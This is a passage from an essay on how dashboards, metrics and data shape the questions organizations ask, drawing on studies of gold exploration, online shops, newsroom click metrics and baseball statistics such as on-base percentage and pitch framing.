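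These gaps had little to do with where the gold was, so Nagaraj could compare discoveries in a block after its first image with discoveries over the same years in blocks that were still waiting for one. He matched the images to a list of 740 major gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. In the published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj (2022) reports that the rate of significant discoveries nearly doubled after a region was mapped. Small exploration companies, known as juniors, increased their share of discoveries from about 10 to 25 per cent.

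Large companies could pay for their own aerial surveys, while small ones often relied on public information or what their founders had learned in earlier jobs. A Landsat image cost between $10 and $50 when the programme began, and this cheap data brought in new explorers where they could act on what they saw. The large companies also found more gold than before, so the newcomers didn't simply replace them. However, the images helped only the large companies in places with unstable politics or uncertain regulation.

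Two differences from the ruby game may explain the contrast. Satellite images gave hints about many places but didn't show what any particular site was worth, so companies still had to drill and had no obvious second-best option to settle for. And a company that waited for a rival to find a deposit couldn't collect its full value, so it had less to gain from free-riding.

The study measures where companies found gold, though, not everywhere they looked. If some companies moved their teams from cloudy regions to regions with clear pictures, part of the doubling would reflect that move. This would also be a streetlight effect, even if it produced more gold.

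### New combinations and new inventions

Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020), in *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, surveyed 331 firms about their practices and analysed patents from more than 2,000 publicly traded companies. They found that data analytics was more common and more valuable in firms that focused on improving their processes or combining a diverse set of existing technologies. It appeared less effective for developing entirely new technologies or for combining technologies from only a few areas of knowledge.

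The first half of that result is evidence of wider search. An engineer can't read every patent outside her field, but software can point her to a technique from another industry that solves her problem. Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that this helps most when inventors work in small, scattered groups, the subject of *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* (Wu, Lou and Hitt, 2019). Such groups know their own problem well but know little about work elsewhere, whereas a centralized team already has ways of finding out.

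Wu explained the other half by saying that "if something's so new, it probably didn't exist in data yet". A company can search more of what people already know and still get little help with what nobody has tried. *Innovation Strategy After IPO*, a study of more than 1,000 companies, found a similar pattern. The quality of companies' innovation tends to fall after they list on the stock market, but it fell less in those that then acquired AI analytics. The difference came mainly from new combinations of existing technologies.

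In *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity*, Wu and Hitt used online résumés to measure data skills at about 330 large firms between 1987 and 2007. Those skills benefited firms that emphasized process improvement but not firms that emphasized innovation, where some estimates were negative. A lack of benefit does not mean that analytics impedes innovation, and Wu said in the interview about her later work that she and her colleagues had no conclusive evidence that it did.

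These studies also don't establish whether analytics changes what a company tries to invent, because a firm that already prefers recombining existing technologies has more reason to hire analysts. Similarly, a library director who already cares about loans has more reason to order a dashboard.

### When a visible option does harm

The satellite study suggests that broad data coverage is safer than data on only one attractive option. Hoelzemann and colleagues draw this lesson and recommend broad public data efforts, or "floodlights," such as Landsat and the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes. They warn that AI systems trained on uneven historical data could reproduce the streetlight effect, but they also cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an example of broad coverage.

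The genome map also shows the limits of this remedy. Two decades after scientists completed it, 1 per cent of genes still received 22 per cent of gene-related publications, according to research that Hoelzemann and colleagues cite. A complete list makes every gene visible, but not equally promising or easy to study. Similarly, a library could put every neighbourhood on its dashboard and still know far more about the ones where people borrow books.

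The value of the known project also matters. In the five-person example, with everything else unchanged, at least one person will find it worthwhile to explore if the known project is worth less than about 5.5. If it is worth more than about 7.3, people who take it twice earn more than the 14.6 that each person in a group with no data can expect. The trap in which nobody explores and everyone earns less requires a value between these two, and a big prize that is neither so common that people look for it anyway nor so rare that looking is a waste.

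A manager will seldom know whether a real project falls in that range, because that depends on the value of options nobody has tried. This makes it hard to follow the researchers' suggestion that firms sometimes limit who sees early results, or delay releasing them unless the lead is clearly excellent. Hiding a moderate success could keep people exploring, but it could also hide the best option available. Someone working alone, with no colleagues whose discoveries she can use, would just lose useful information.

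Protecting people from losses when they explore avoids that problem, because everyone can still see the data. In the five-person example, a manager could assign one person to the known project and the other four to the unknown ones. If everyone then moved to the best project, the group would average about 15.4 per person instead of 12. The four explorers would expect to earn less than their colleague in the first period, so the manager would have to make up the difference or at least not penalize them for it.

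A county could do something similar by paying for one branch to run the book van for a year and leaving that branch out of the loan comparisons. The heads of the other eight branches could keep opening on Sundays and would still learn whether the van worked. But someone at the county would have to choose which experiment to fund, and might well start by looking at the loan figures.

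## What did analytics change inside companies and newsrooms?

The library example is invented, but researchers have studied real organizations before and after they adopted a dashboard. Small online shops are among the easiest to study because software records what they sell, at what price and to whom. Newsrooms are harder to measure but more revealing in one respect, because newspapers publish the results of the questions they chose to ask.

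### Online shops that watched their numbers

Berman and Israeli (2022), in *The Value of Descriptive Analytics*, studied more than 1,500 online shops that signed up for the same dashboard. "Descriptive" means the tool mainly reports what has happened, such as last month's sales, and leaves the owner to decide what to do. The shops earned 4 to 10 per cent more per week on average after adopting the dashboard.

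In an earlier working paper with the same title, Berman and Israeli (2020) describe a sample of 1,164 mostly small shops, half of which took in less than about $4,750 a week. The dashboard combined data from each shop's website, payment services and other sales channels into more than 20 metrics, including average order size, the cost of winning a new customer and the share of revenue from returning customers. Nearly all the shops already used Google Analytics, so they were buying a more convenient view of their business rather than their first analytics tool.

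Owners chose whether and when to sign up, and they may have done so because their shops were already growing. To account for this, the researchers compared each adopter with a mix of shops that hadn't adopted yet, weighted to closely match the adopter's revenue in the months before it signed up. The estimated effect was the gap in revenue that opened afterwards. The result applies to shops that eventually wanted a dashboard, and its size depends on the sample and method. The working paper had put the gain at 13 to 20 per cent, well above the published figure.

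About one in ten adopters never logged in, and their shops earned no more than before. If the gain had come from something else owners did at the same time, such as hiring a new manager, these shops should have gained too. This check is useful but not conclusive, because owners who never open a tool they signed up for may also be neglecting other parts of the business.

The working paper also found no significant change in five measures of pricing, though an owner who sees that few visitors buy anything could cut her prices. The evidence was inconclusive on advertising budgets, which an owner could change on seeing that each new customer costs too much. Owners did add software to their websites, some to attract new visitors and some for personalization, such as recommending products or showing advertisements to people who had visited before. Shops that used the dashboard then had more visitors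 and customers, sold a wider range of products and earned more from returning customers, while the average order stayed the same size.

Owners who never logged in to the dashboard also installed prospecting software, so its figures can't have prompted them to ask who else would buy from them. Unlike the owners who used the dashboard, they didn't earn more afterwards. Berman and Israeli suggest that the dashboard helps owners monitor their other tools. For example, an owner might try two ways of recommending products, watch the revenue from returning customers and keep the one that raises it. The dashboard would then be helping her carry out a plan to grow that she probably had before she bought it. The researchers say their data fit this explanation but can't prove it, and the comparison with shops that never logged in is rough because there were so few of them.

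In 2016 eBay began giving sellers access to a new dashboard, Seller Hub, in seven stages. It selected each group at random, which removes the problem of owners choosing for themselves whether to get the tool. In *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023) compared sellers who had access with those still waiting. Most of the sellers sold between $10,000 and $100,000 worth of goods a year on the site. Access raised weekly revenue by 3.6 per cent on average, even though some sellers who had it never used the dashboard. For those who adopted it, the estimate was 12.5 per cent, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

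As in the first study, average prices didn't rise. Sellers listed more items and received better feedback from buyers, and more than a third of the gain came from actively monitoring performance reports. Because eBay decided who got the tool and when, this is strong evidence that a dashboard can change what people do. It is weaker evidence that a dashboard changes the questions they ask, because a seller who lists more items may have started to wonder what else people want, or may just be doing the same work faster.

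Sellers who improve their service, for example by starting to answer messages within the hour, may be responding to eBay's priorities as much as to their customers'. A seller's standing on eBay affects how high her items appear in search results, and the dashboard makes that standing easier to watch. The interests of buyers, sellers and eBay seem to coincide here, but eBay designs the screen that so many small businesses use, and it could direct their attention elsewhere if its interests changed.

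Both studies mostly support the idea that analytics improves execution, which fits Wu, Hitt and Lou's finding that analytics is more valuable in firms focused on improving their processes. Neither study could easily have detected whether an organization had stopped asking a question. Suppose a clothing designer stops sketching next year's dresses to adjust her product recommendations. Her revenue would rise at first, but the working paper's main analysis follows shops for only about six months after they adopt the dashboard, so it could miss a later decline. A shop owner also risks less by concentrating on revenue than a library does by concentrating on loans, because revenue is much closer to a shop's purpose than loans are to a library's.

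### Managers who explored their own data

Interviews can show more directly what people ask, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a change. For *Shaping Problems, Not Decisions* (2015), Williams, Boland and Lyytinen interviewed 23 people in 2014, all familiar with Tableau, a program for building interactive charts. Thirteen were analysts, nine were managers or other decision-makers, and one ran databases. They worked in seven industries, including insurance and professional sport.

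Traditionally, a manager asks an analyst a question and waits for a report, then waits again if the report raises another question. With Tableau, she can change the chart herself. One person the researchers interviewed hadn't known the information was available and, after learning how to get it, could "ask a lot more questions" than usual.

The interviewees often described prolonging an analysis to look at a decision from several angles, rather than simply reaching it faster, and 19 of the 23 talked about working in repeated rounds. Williams and colleagues conclude that managers who work this way find problems as well as solve them. In Simon's terms, using the tool had involved them in the intelligence phase, which they might otherwise have left to their analysts.

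But people can ask more questions without asking about a wider range of subjects. One interviewee said leaders should push staff who report 20 per cent growth to explain it and say whether it should have been 30 per cent. Those are good questions, but they are about a number the organization was already watching. Another interviewee said visual analysis always left them wanting more data. The library's research team, with its 10-hour week, would also have reported asking many more questions after it got its new tool, and all the extra ones would have been about loans. To find out whether the range of questions had widened, a researcher would need to list the subjects managers investigated before and after they got a new tool, and note which ones required information from outside the system.

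Some of the new questions were about the tool itself. One interviewee said people were confused when figures came from many places and kept changing, and asked which was "the real number". Another said that people who wanted managers to judge them at the end of the quarter objected to having their performance visible every day.

Williams and colleagues recruited people from their own professional network and looked for organizations deeply committed to this kind of software, so participants were likely to speak well of it. The study also relies on their own accounts, with no comparison group and no records from before the software arrived. Still, it makes plausible one way the software could widen the questions people ask. A branch head who can rearrange the loan data by street, which a fixed dashboard wouldn't allow, might notice that the housing estate shows no loans.

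### A forecast in which nothing changes

Some of the most influential decision-support tools are spreadsheets that estimate whether a project is worth paying for. The standard method is discounted cash flow, which converts future income into its value today. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, 110 received next year is worth 100 now. An analyst adds up these discounted amounts and subtracts the project's cost to find its net present value. If the result is negative, the project may never reach the people who could approve it.

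In *Innovation Killers*, a 2008 article in Harvard Business Review, Clayton Christensen, Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih argued that tools like this bias companies against new ventures. Christensen was known for the theory of disruptive innovation, which describes how leading companies lose markets to newcomers whose products are at first worse but cheaper or more convenient. Chiefmartec's *How finance hobbles marketing innovation* explains that analysts compare a new project with doing nothing, and mistakenly assume that a company that does nothing will go on earning what it earns today. In a changing market, it will probably earn less.

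An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A publisher's travel guides earn 100 a year. If it spends 100 now on an app, the guides and the app together will earn 110 a year for five years.

| Option | Income in years 1 to 5 | Value today, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build the app for 100 | 110, 110, 110, 110, 110 | 317 |
| Do nothing, if sales stay level | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 379 |
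| Do nothing, if sales fall | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 273 |

With the same app forecast, cost and discount rate, the app appears to lose 62 if the publisher assumes level sales of its guides, but gains 44 if it assumes falling sales. The app is worth building if income from the guides would otherwise fall by more than about 6 a year. The publisher's managers should therefore be discussing how fast the guides will decline, but using a spreadsheet built on level sales settles that question before they meet.

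A related objection to new products is that they will "cannibalise" existing ones by taking their customers. *you should be a cannibal* (2010) traces this objection to the same flaw, because the existing product's performance will decline if the company does nothing.

The formula accepts falling sales as readily as level ones. But an analyst can take the level figure straight from last year's accounts, while anyone who enters a decline has to defend a guess, perhaps in front of the colleagues who produce the guides. A falling baseline is also open to abuse, because someone who wants the app can choose a decline steep enough to justify almost any project. Showing managers both baselines, as the table does, would at least get them to argue about which is more realistic.

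*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to other financial metrics. A company that judges itself by profit as a percentage of sales has a reason to drop its cheapest products. Large steel mills gave up the reinforcing bar market to smaller rivals, and Christensen and colleagues suggest that the large mills might have defended it if they had measured profit per ton. A company can also improve a ratio by shrinking its denominator. When Boeing outsourced nearly all production of its 787 aircraft, a senior engineer blamed the decision on a wish to raise the return on net assets, which goes up when a company owns less. According to Christensen and colleagues, Boeing's chief executive later confirmed the engineer's account.

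People who favour the theory of disruptive innovation chose these examples, and Christensen and colleagues themselves present the effect of metrics on innovation as a subject for future research. The theory is also disputed. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh drew on surveys and interviews with experts about 77 of Christensen's cases and argued that many didn't fit the theory's conditions or predictions. The arithmetic of the travel guides doesn't depend on the theory, because it applies whenever sales would have fallen, whatever the reason. But it doesn't show how often companies make this mistake, or how many good projects they turn down because of it.

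The choice of baseline also frames the problem. The app looks like an optional extra if the baseline is level sales, but like a defence if the baseline is falling sales. Christensen and colleagues cite Clark Gilbert's research on how newspapers responded to digital media. He found that executives committed more resources to an innovation when they saw it as a threat than when they saw it as an opportunity, although the money alone often wasn't enough to make their organizations change.

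### What clicks made comparable

The editor of a printed newspaper knew how many copies it sold but had little idea how many people read each article. Once newspapers moved online, web analytics software could count the readers of every article and show the figures within seconds. In Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018), the sociologist Angèle Christin explains that editors can now use clicks to compare articles that they couldn't compare before, and that this changes the hierarchy among journalists. An investigation into school funding and a piece of celebrity gossip can appear in the same ranking. Editors could now ask every hour which article had done better that day, which is a clearer change than anything in the studies of online shops.

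Clicks also affected income, because most news sites depended on advertising and charged for it by audience size. For *Web analytics in the workplace*, Christin (2015) spent several years shadowing web journalists and editors in New York and Paris. Editors used live traffic to decide which stories to make more or less prominent on the homepage. Some also consulted it when deciding whom to hire or promote, and several sites paid writers a share of the advertising revenue from their articles. Writers often made cynical remarks about their readers' taste for sex, scandals and celebrities, yet felt discouraged when their own articles drew few clicks.

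Christin's observations show that editors moved stories in response to traffic, but not how often they did so or how much it changed what readers saw. Measuring this would be difficult because a story's position affects its clicks. Suppose any story would get three times as many clicks in the top place on a homepage as in the fifth. If the top story gets 2,000 clicks an hour and the fifth gets 1,000, the top story looks twice as popular on the dashboard, but the fifth would get 3,000 in the top place. An editor who relies on the raw figures will leave the weaker story at the top, where its continued lead will seem to confirm her decision.

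To separate the two effects, a researcher could record each story's traffic and position throughout the day, then compare stories that started in similar positions to see whether the more popular ones were more likely to move up. Finding out whether clicks change which stories journalists write would take longer, because the researcher would need to compare what editors assigned over months or years, ideally in newsrooms that got the software at different times.

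Traffic data affected what writers produced in at least one newsroom. The sociologist Caitlin Petre writes in Columbia Journalism Review that from 2011 to 2015 she interviewed and observed people at The New York Times, the online publisher Gawker Media and Chartbeat, a company that sells newsrooms a dashboard of live traffic. In Nieman Lab, she describes an experiment at Gawker in which the editor A. J. Daulerio assigned a writer to spend the day chasing traffic. The writer could post almost anything likely to "make the little Chartbeat meter freak out", except photo galleries, pornography and racist posts. Daulerio's suggestions included videos of dancing cats and fights in Burger King bathrooms.

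The writer used the meter to choose subjects that day, but only because an editor had said to, and within rules the editor had set. Christin thinks newsrooms could deliberately divide their work this way. One part would produce popular stories, and the income would pay for investigative reporting in the other, a model she says BuzzFeed and some other newsrooms had recently adopted. Newsrooms would then use the metric to choose some questions while protecting others from it. This would probably stop working if managers began to rank both groups on the same list.

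According to the Tow Center, the Columbia University research centre that published Petre's findings, supporters of audience metrics argue that they make the media more democratic, because editors alone used to dictate which events were important enough to report. They have a point, since an editor who believes that nobody cares about rents might learn otherwise from the traffic. But clicks only record choices between published stories, made by people already on the site. Like the library's loan figures, they can't show what people who never visit would like to read, or whether anyone wants a story that nobody has written.

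### The same software in New York and Paris

Christin did her main fieldwork in two newsrooms between 2011 and 2015, according to *Metrics at work*, Hartley's (2020) review of the book Christin later wrote about them. She uses invented names for both, calling the New York site The Notebook and the Paris site LaPlace. Both newsrooms measured clicks with the same software.

Christin found that writers in Paris paid more attention to clicks than writers in New York. She had reason to expect the opposite, because the French state heavily subsidizes the news media, so French newsrooms face less commercial pressure than American ones. According to a summary of her research in The Society Pages, editors in New York relied heavily on the numbers and often set traffic goals, while staff writers paid them less attention. In Paris, editors gave the numbers less weight and sometimes said that relying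 on them hindered journalistic integrity, but writers followed the popularity of their articles closely. Some of these writers said that high or low figures affected their mood at work or their decisions about what to report.

Christin (2018) argues in *Counting Clicks* that numbers can take on different meanings in different places, whereas sociologists often emphasize how metrics make organizations more alike. In New York, clicks mainly meant revenue, and writers treated traffic as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists. They could judge their work by a professional standard of editorial excellence instead, and their editors took responsibility for the site's commercial success. In Paris, writers saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate, which French journalists have long regarded as part of their job.

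Each newsroom's organization reinforced the difference. The Notebook had clear roles and central authority, so its writers could leave traffic to the people responsible for it. LaPlace had a looser hierarchy, and its journalists had to work out more of the rules themselves. A public score that changed every few seconds may have been their clearest sign of how they were doing.

Writers in the newsroom with less commercial pressure became more attached to clicks, much as governments came to care about their rank in the Human Development Index. If a newsroom abolished bonuses for traffic, its writers might still check the figures every few minutes.

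These differences could affect the news at different stages. Where editors use traffic data, they can change which finished stories readers notice, or set goals that influence the next day's assignments. Where writers follow traffic, a subject may be lost earlier because nobody proposes it. An editor can reject a trivial idea proposed for its traffic, but will have trouble noticing that a writer has held back a serious one. According to the Sydney Review of Books, the French editors used metrics as a guide but not as a clear criterion for their decisions, and felt more responsible for publishing important work regardless of its traffic. That may have limited the effect on what LaPlace published.

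Comparing one newsroom in each country can't separate the effect of national culture from the effect of how each office happened to work. Adding a centralized newsroom in Paris or a loosely run one in New York would help. In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) compares two newsrooms in one country, and the comparison suggests that nationality is only part of the explanation. Gawker and The New York Times were both Chartbeat clients. Gawker was known for letting metrics drive its decisions, while representatives of the Times newsroom had for years publicly dismissed using metrics to inform editorial work. Tow Center's *Case Studies and Methods* adds that the Times had only recently upgraded from the most basic version of the dashboard to the one that Gawker and most other large newsrooms used. Gawker's interest in traffic may be why it had the better version first.

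Newsroom culture also influenced the tool. According to the Tow Center's summary of Petre's research, Chartbeat designed its dashboard to show respect for journalists' judgement, make low traffic less discouraging and give newsrooms occasions to celebrate. The company had a commercial reason for this, since journalists were unlikely to welcome a product that presented a machine's judgement as better than theirs. But this design could also help a metric gain influence among people who would otherwise have resisted it. Petre found that traffic rankings can overshadow other ways of judging work and strongly affect journalists' emotions and morale.

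Journalists also judged work by a standard that no dashboard displayed. Christin contrasts newsrooms with Amazon, where she thinks success is fairly easy to measure as new clients or items shipped. For most editors and journalists, the least disputable sign of success was still a Pulitzer Prize, the leading American award for journalism. A reporter who wants six months for an investigation can appeal to that standard even if her last article attracted few readers. The branch head who wants to talk about the housing estate has no equivalent, which may be one reason the same kind of dashboard could narrow discussion more in a library than in a newsroom.

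Publications that win prizes still need revenue to pay their staff. Christin (2014) describes journalism as both a public good and a commodity, and concludes that no single strategy for handling metrics suits every publication. She has suggested that reading time may be a better measure for journalists who want to influence public debate. An editor who ranked stories by reading time would have a reason to ask which stories held people's attention instead of which headlines drew the most clicks. But Christin told Stanford News that the whole system would have to change before such measures could become widely used. As long as advertisers pay for the number of visitors, advertising staff will keep asking about clicks even if editors stop.

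## Did statistics change what baseball clubs look for?

Success is easier to measure for a baseball club than for a newspaper or a library, because a club has a good year if it wins games. Results and player salaries are public in Major League Baseball, the top league in North America, so researchers can estimate how much a skill helps a club win and how much clubs pay for it. If clubs start paying more for a skill after statistics reveal its value, the statistics may have changed what clubs look for, though not necessarily the questions they ask.

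### The price of reaching base

Each team normally gets 27 outs in a game, three in each of nine innings, and tries to score as many runs as it can before using them up. A batter who gets a hit reaches at least first base, and a home run takes him round all the bases to score. A batter also walks to first base if he doesn't swing at four pitches outside the strike zone (the area above home plate, roughly between his knees and chest).

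Batting average, the traditional measure of a batter, ignores walks. It divides his hits by his at-bats, which are his turns at the plate minus walks and a few other cases. Slugging percentage divides the bases he gains from hits by his at-bats, so a single counts as one and a home run as four. On-base percentage is roughly the share of his turns at the plate in which he reaches base, so a walk counts as much as a hit. Two invented batters show how much these measures can differ.

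| | Patient batter | Power hitter |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at the plate | 600 | 600 |
| Walks | 100 | 30 |
| Singles, doubles, home runs | 100, 20, 10 | 80, 35, 35 |
| Batting average | .260 | .263 |
| On-base percentage | .383 | .300 |
| Slugging percentage | .360 | .509 |

The power hitter gains far more bases from his hits, but the patient batter makes 50 fewer outs, almost two full games' worth.

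In *Moneyball* (2003), Michael Lewis described how Billy Beane, general manager of the Oakland Athletics, built a winning team on a small budget by signing players who were good at reaching base. Beane relied on sabermetrics, the statistical study of baseball. Lewis claimed that other clubs paid too much for power and too little for reaching base.

*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (Hakes and Sauer, 2006) tested this claim with data from 1999 to 2004. It estimated how much each skill added to a team's winning percentage, and how much it added to a player's salary the following year, allowing for his position, playing time and bargaining rights. If clubs priced skills well, the skills that contributed more to winning would also raise salaries more.

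Hakes and Sauer's estimates suggest that clubs undervalued on-base percentage relative to slugging. *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's* (Audette, 2020) lists these estimates beside Audette's own. A team with an on-base percentage ten points (0.010) above its opponents' won about 3.3 more games in a 162-game season, while the same advantage in slugging brought only about 1.5. But from 2000 to 2003, ten points of on-base percentage raised a player's pay by about 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for slugging. In 2004, the first season after the book came out, the figures were 3.7 and 2.2 per cent. Hakes and Sauer concluded that the market had corrected the mistake as knowledge of it spread.

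The 2004 figures come from a single season and 340 players, and their margins of error are so wide that the jump in pay for reaching base could be due to chance. Audette, then an undergraduate at the University of Vermont, found a similar jump in 2004 and extended the analysis to 2017. He used players' ages as a stand-in for their bargaining rights.

| Seasons | Extra pay for ten points of on-base percentage | Extra pay for ten points of slugging |
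|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 2004 | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 2005–2008 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 2009–2012 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 2013–2017 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

In his data, clubs went back to paying the old prices within a year. Pay for reaching base rose later, but too late to be a simple response to the book, and the yearly figures rise and fall without a clear trend.

### Why the studies disagree

A player's salary doesn't always show what clubs currently value. Clubs control a player's rights for his first years in the league, so many players can't negotiate freely, and a veteran's salary in 2004 may come from a contract he signed in 2001. In *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, Holmes, Simmons and Berri therefore looked only at new contracts signed by free agents, who can sign with any club. They found no long-term change in how clubs paid for on-base percentage, but pay for power,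 measured as bases per hit, went up. They concluded that the market was efficient both before and after *Moneyball* was published.

The focus on free agents doesn't fully explain that result, because another study of free agents found the opposite. In that study, which economist Michael Wenz reviewed for Baseball Prospectus, Daniel Brown, Charles Link and Seth Rubin used data from 1996 to 2011. They found that on-base percentage rarely predicted free agents' pay before 2003 but often did afterwards. They found no such change for players with fewer bargaining rights.

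Some of the difference could come from how researchers measure power. A single raises both on-base and slugging percentage, so the two tend to rise together, and researchers have to decide how much of a player's pay to attribute to each. Bases per hit separates power from the ability to get hits, so using it instead of slugging percentage may change that split.

Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, a paper from a Japanese government research institute, object to comparing on-base percentage and slugging point by point, because clubs differ about twice as much in slugging. The standard deviation across clubs (roughly, how far values tend to lie from the average) is 15 points for on-base percentage and 29 points for slugging. One point of on-base percentage can therefore be worth more than one point of slugging, even though slugging explains more of the difference between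 good and bad teams.

A club deciding what to pay for ten extra points needs to know the value per point, but explaining why one team finished above another also requires knowing how much the teams differ.

Yashiki and Nakazono analysed the seasons from 1989 to 2018. The table converts their estimates into approximate wins for a team and extra pay for a player, both for an improvement of one standard deviation.

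| | Wins, to 2003 | Pay, to 2003 | Wins, from 2004 | Pay, from 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-base percentage | 5 | 3% | 3 | 10% |
| Slugging percentage | 5 | 23% | 5 | 15% |

They conclude that clubs priced the skills efficiently before 2003 and less efficiently afterwards, probably because of *Moneyball*. But their estimates allow almost the opposite reading. Before 2003, the two skills contributed about equally to wins, yet slugging raised pay more than seven times as much. Afterwards, slugging contributed more to wins and raised pay more, in similar proportions. Their claim that slugging became underpaid fits better with a version of the analysis that measures pay in dollars instead of percentages. In that version, the two skills raised pay by about the same amount after 2003, but a few very large contracts can strongly affect a comparison in dollars.

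Fairly good evidence suggests that clubs once paid too little for reaching base, though Holmes and colleagues dispute this. The evidence for a lasting correction is mixed, and it is even harder to show that the book caused one. Wenz points out that the steroid scandals of those years may have made clubs wary of expensive power hitters, or that several clubs may have been about to make the same discovery anyway, since data were becoming easier to get in many industries. He suggests checking whether clubs that already employed analysts in 2003 responded differently from the rest.

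### A new price or a new question?

Even a lasting rise in pay would mainly show that clubs had revalued a skill they already knew about. According to Baseball Prospectus, analysts including Bill James and Pete Palmer had documented the importance of on-base percentage by the mid-1980s. Any general manager could look up how often a player walked. This resembles the library's heads moving an existing item up their agenda rather than adding a new one.

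Clubs may have asked a newer question of their scouts, who travel to watch players and advise on which to sign. In The Ringer (2019), Ben Lindbergh describes the standard report, in which scouts graded players on five physical "tools". When Keith Law worked for the Toronto Blue Jays in the early 2000s, the club averaged the five grades, including one for running speed, although the general manager had made clear that he didn't care whether players could run.

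Law pushed Toronto to add a grade for plate discipline, a batter's ability to leave bad pitches alone. The club had little reliable pitch data on amateur players, so it needed scouts to watch for this. Law also hoped the grade would show scouts what the club valued. Without a grade for plate discipline, he says, a scout "may simply not think about it at all". His account explains why the club added the grade but doesn't establish that it helped Toronto sign better players.

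### A skill that coaches knew and executives didn't

The same old-fashioned reports valued catchers more for their throwing arms than for how they received the ball. That changed with pitch framing. The umpire stands behind the catcher and has to judge a fast pitch after it has crossed the plate. He is more likely to call a strike on a pitch at the edge of the strike zone if the catcher barely moves his glove, while a catcher who lunges and lets his glove drift outwards can lose a strike on a pitch that passed through the zone.

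Catchers had practised pitch framing for decades (Porat-Gibsh, *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?*, 2026). But nobody could say how much it was worth until a tracking system called PITCHf/x began to record where each pitch crossed the plate. Around 2008 and 2009, independent analysts used the data to estimate each catcher's effect.

The basic method is to compare how often umpires call a strike on pitches in a given place with how often they do so when a particular catcher receives them. Suppose umpires call strikes on half of all pitches at a certain spot on the edge of the zone. A catcher who gets 60 strikes on 100 pitches there has gained 10. Analysts add up these gains and losses over a season and convert them into runs, since each extra strike makes it a little harder for the other team to score.

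In The Hardball Times' *Pitch Framing Was Doomed From the Start*, Jeff Sullivan reports estimates that José Molina's pitch framing saved his team 36 runs in 2008, while Ryan Doumit's lost his team 63. Ten runs are worth roughly one win, so the gap between them was worth about ten wins in a season. These were extreme cases, but different methods mostly agreed, and catchers who did well one year tended to do well the next, which suggests that the estimates measured a real skill. They also contradicted the prevailing view among sabermetric analysts that the way catchers received pitches made no real difference in their value.

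Clubs responded by changing which catchers they signed and how they trained them. The Tampa Bay Rays signed Molina cheaply, partly for his pitch framing. The Houston Astros, Los Angeles Angels and San Diego Padres worked with particular catchers to improve their framing. By 2016, according to Sullivan, every club wanted catchers who received the ball well.

He looked for signs of this in how many more strikes each club got than its pitch locations would predict. The standard deviation between clubs fell from 219 strikes in 2011 to 122 in 2016. The gap between the best and worst clubs, 964 strikes in 2011, fell by more than half. Of the years he studied, 2011 had the widest spread, so starting there slightly exaggerates the fall, but the spread was almost as wide in 2008.

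Sullivan thinks poor catchers were improving or losing their jobs. That is plausible, but the spread between clubs would also shrink if umpires became harder to fool, as several readers pointed out in the comments on his article. His measure can't separate the two explanations because it compares clubs with one another and doesn't track whether catchers overall were improving.

He wrote that the numbers "answered questions we didn't know we had". A coach could fairly object to that "we", because coaches had long asked how a catcher should hold his glove. One reader remembered learning pitch framing in a children's league in 1998 or 1999, and disliked hearing that analysts had discovered it. The people who build a team did have new questions, such as how many runs a catcher's glove is worth and whether to sign a weak hitter who is very good at receiving the ball. They could hardly have asked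 these usefully without a number for a catcher's receiving to compare with his batting.

For that reason, pitch framing is better evidence than on-base percentage that a tool can lead an organization to ask a new question. The tool could also have made something else a lower priority. The reader who had learned pitch framing as a child also wondered whether catchers had become worse hitters since framing statistics appeared. Training a catcher to receive the ball better needn't harm his batting, but a club that chooses one catcher over another for his framing may give up some hits.

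Sullivan predicted that clubs looking for good pitch framing would eventually "prioritize it right into insignificance". Once every catcher is good at framing, a club gains little by asking who is best. In the library, by contrast, staff stopped asking about people who never visited, even though they had never found the answer. The best defensive catchers are now hard to tell apart. Sports Info Solutions' *Who's The Best Defensive Catcher This Year?* (2026) reports that in early September the top six catchers in its overall defensive ranking were within two runs of one another. At every other position except pitcher, the gap between first and sixth was at least nine runs.

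### When players could challenge the umpire

In 2026 the league reduced the value of pitch framing by introducing the Automated Ball-Strike Challenge System. An umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, catcher or pitcher can immediately tap his cap or helmet to have a tracking system check the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it is wrong, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. The automated strike zone extends from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height, or about 49 to 98 centimetres above the ground for a man 183 centimetres tall.

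A strike that a catcher gains by framing a pitch can now be overturned seconds later. TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* reports that the 30 best pitch framers saved an average of 0.704 runs per 100 innings in 2025 but only 0.565 early in the 2026 season, a drop of nearly 20 per cent. Over 1,000 innings, that is about 5.7 runs saved instead of 7. The loss is real but modest, and some of it may continue the earlier narrowing. But leaders usually look more exceptional early in a season, before luck evens out, so the true drop may be larger.

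Pitch framing has kept most of its value because players challenge so few pitches. The league tried the challenge system in 2025 in Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues. An MLB.com article, *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), reports that players there challenged only about 3 per cent of the calls they could have challenged. Even for pitches at the edges of the zone that batters let pass, they challenged under 7 per cent. Good framing could also tempt a batter into wasting a challenge. Tom Verducci of Sports Illustrated thought that the new system only slightly reduced the effect of framing.

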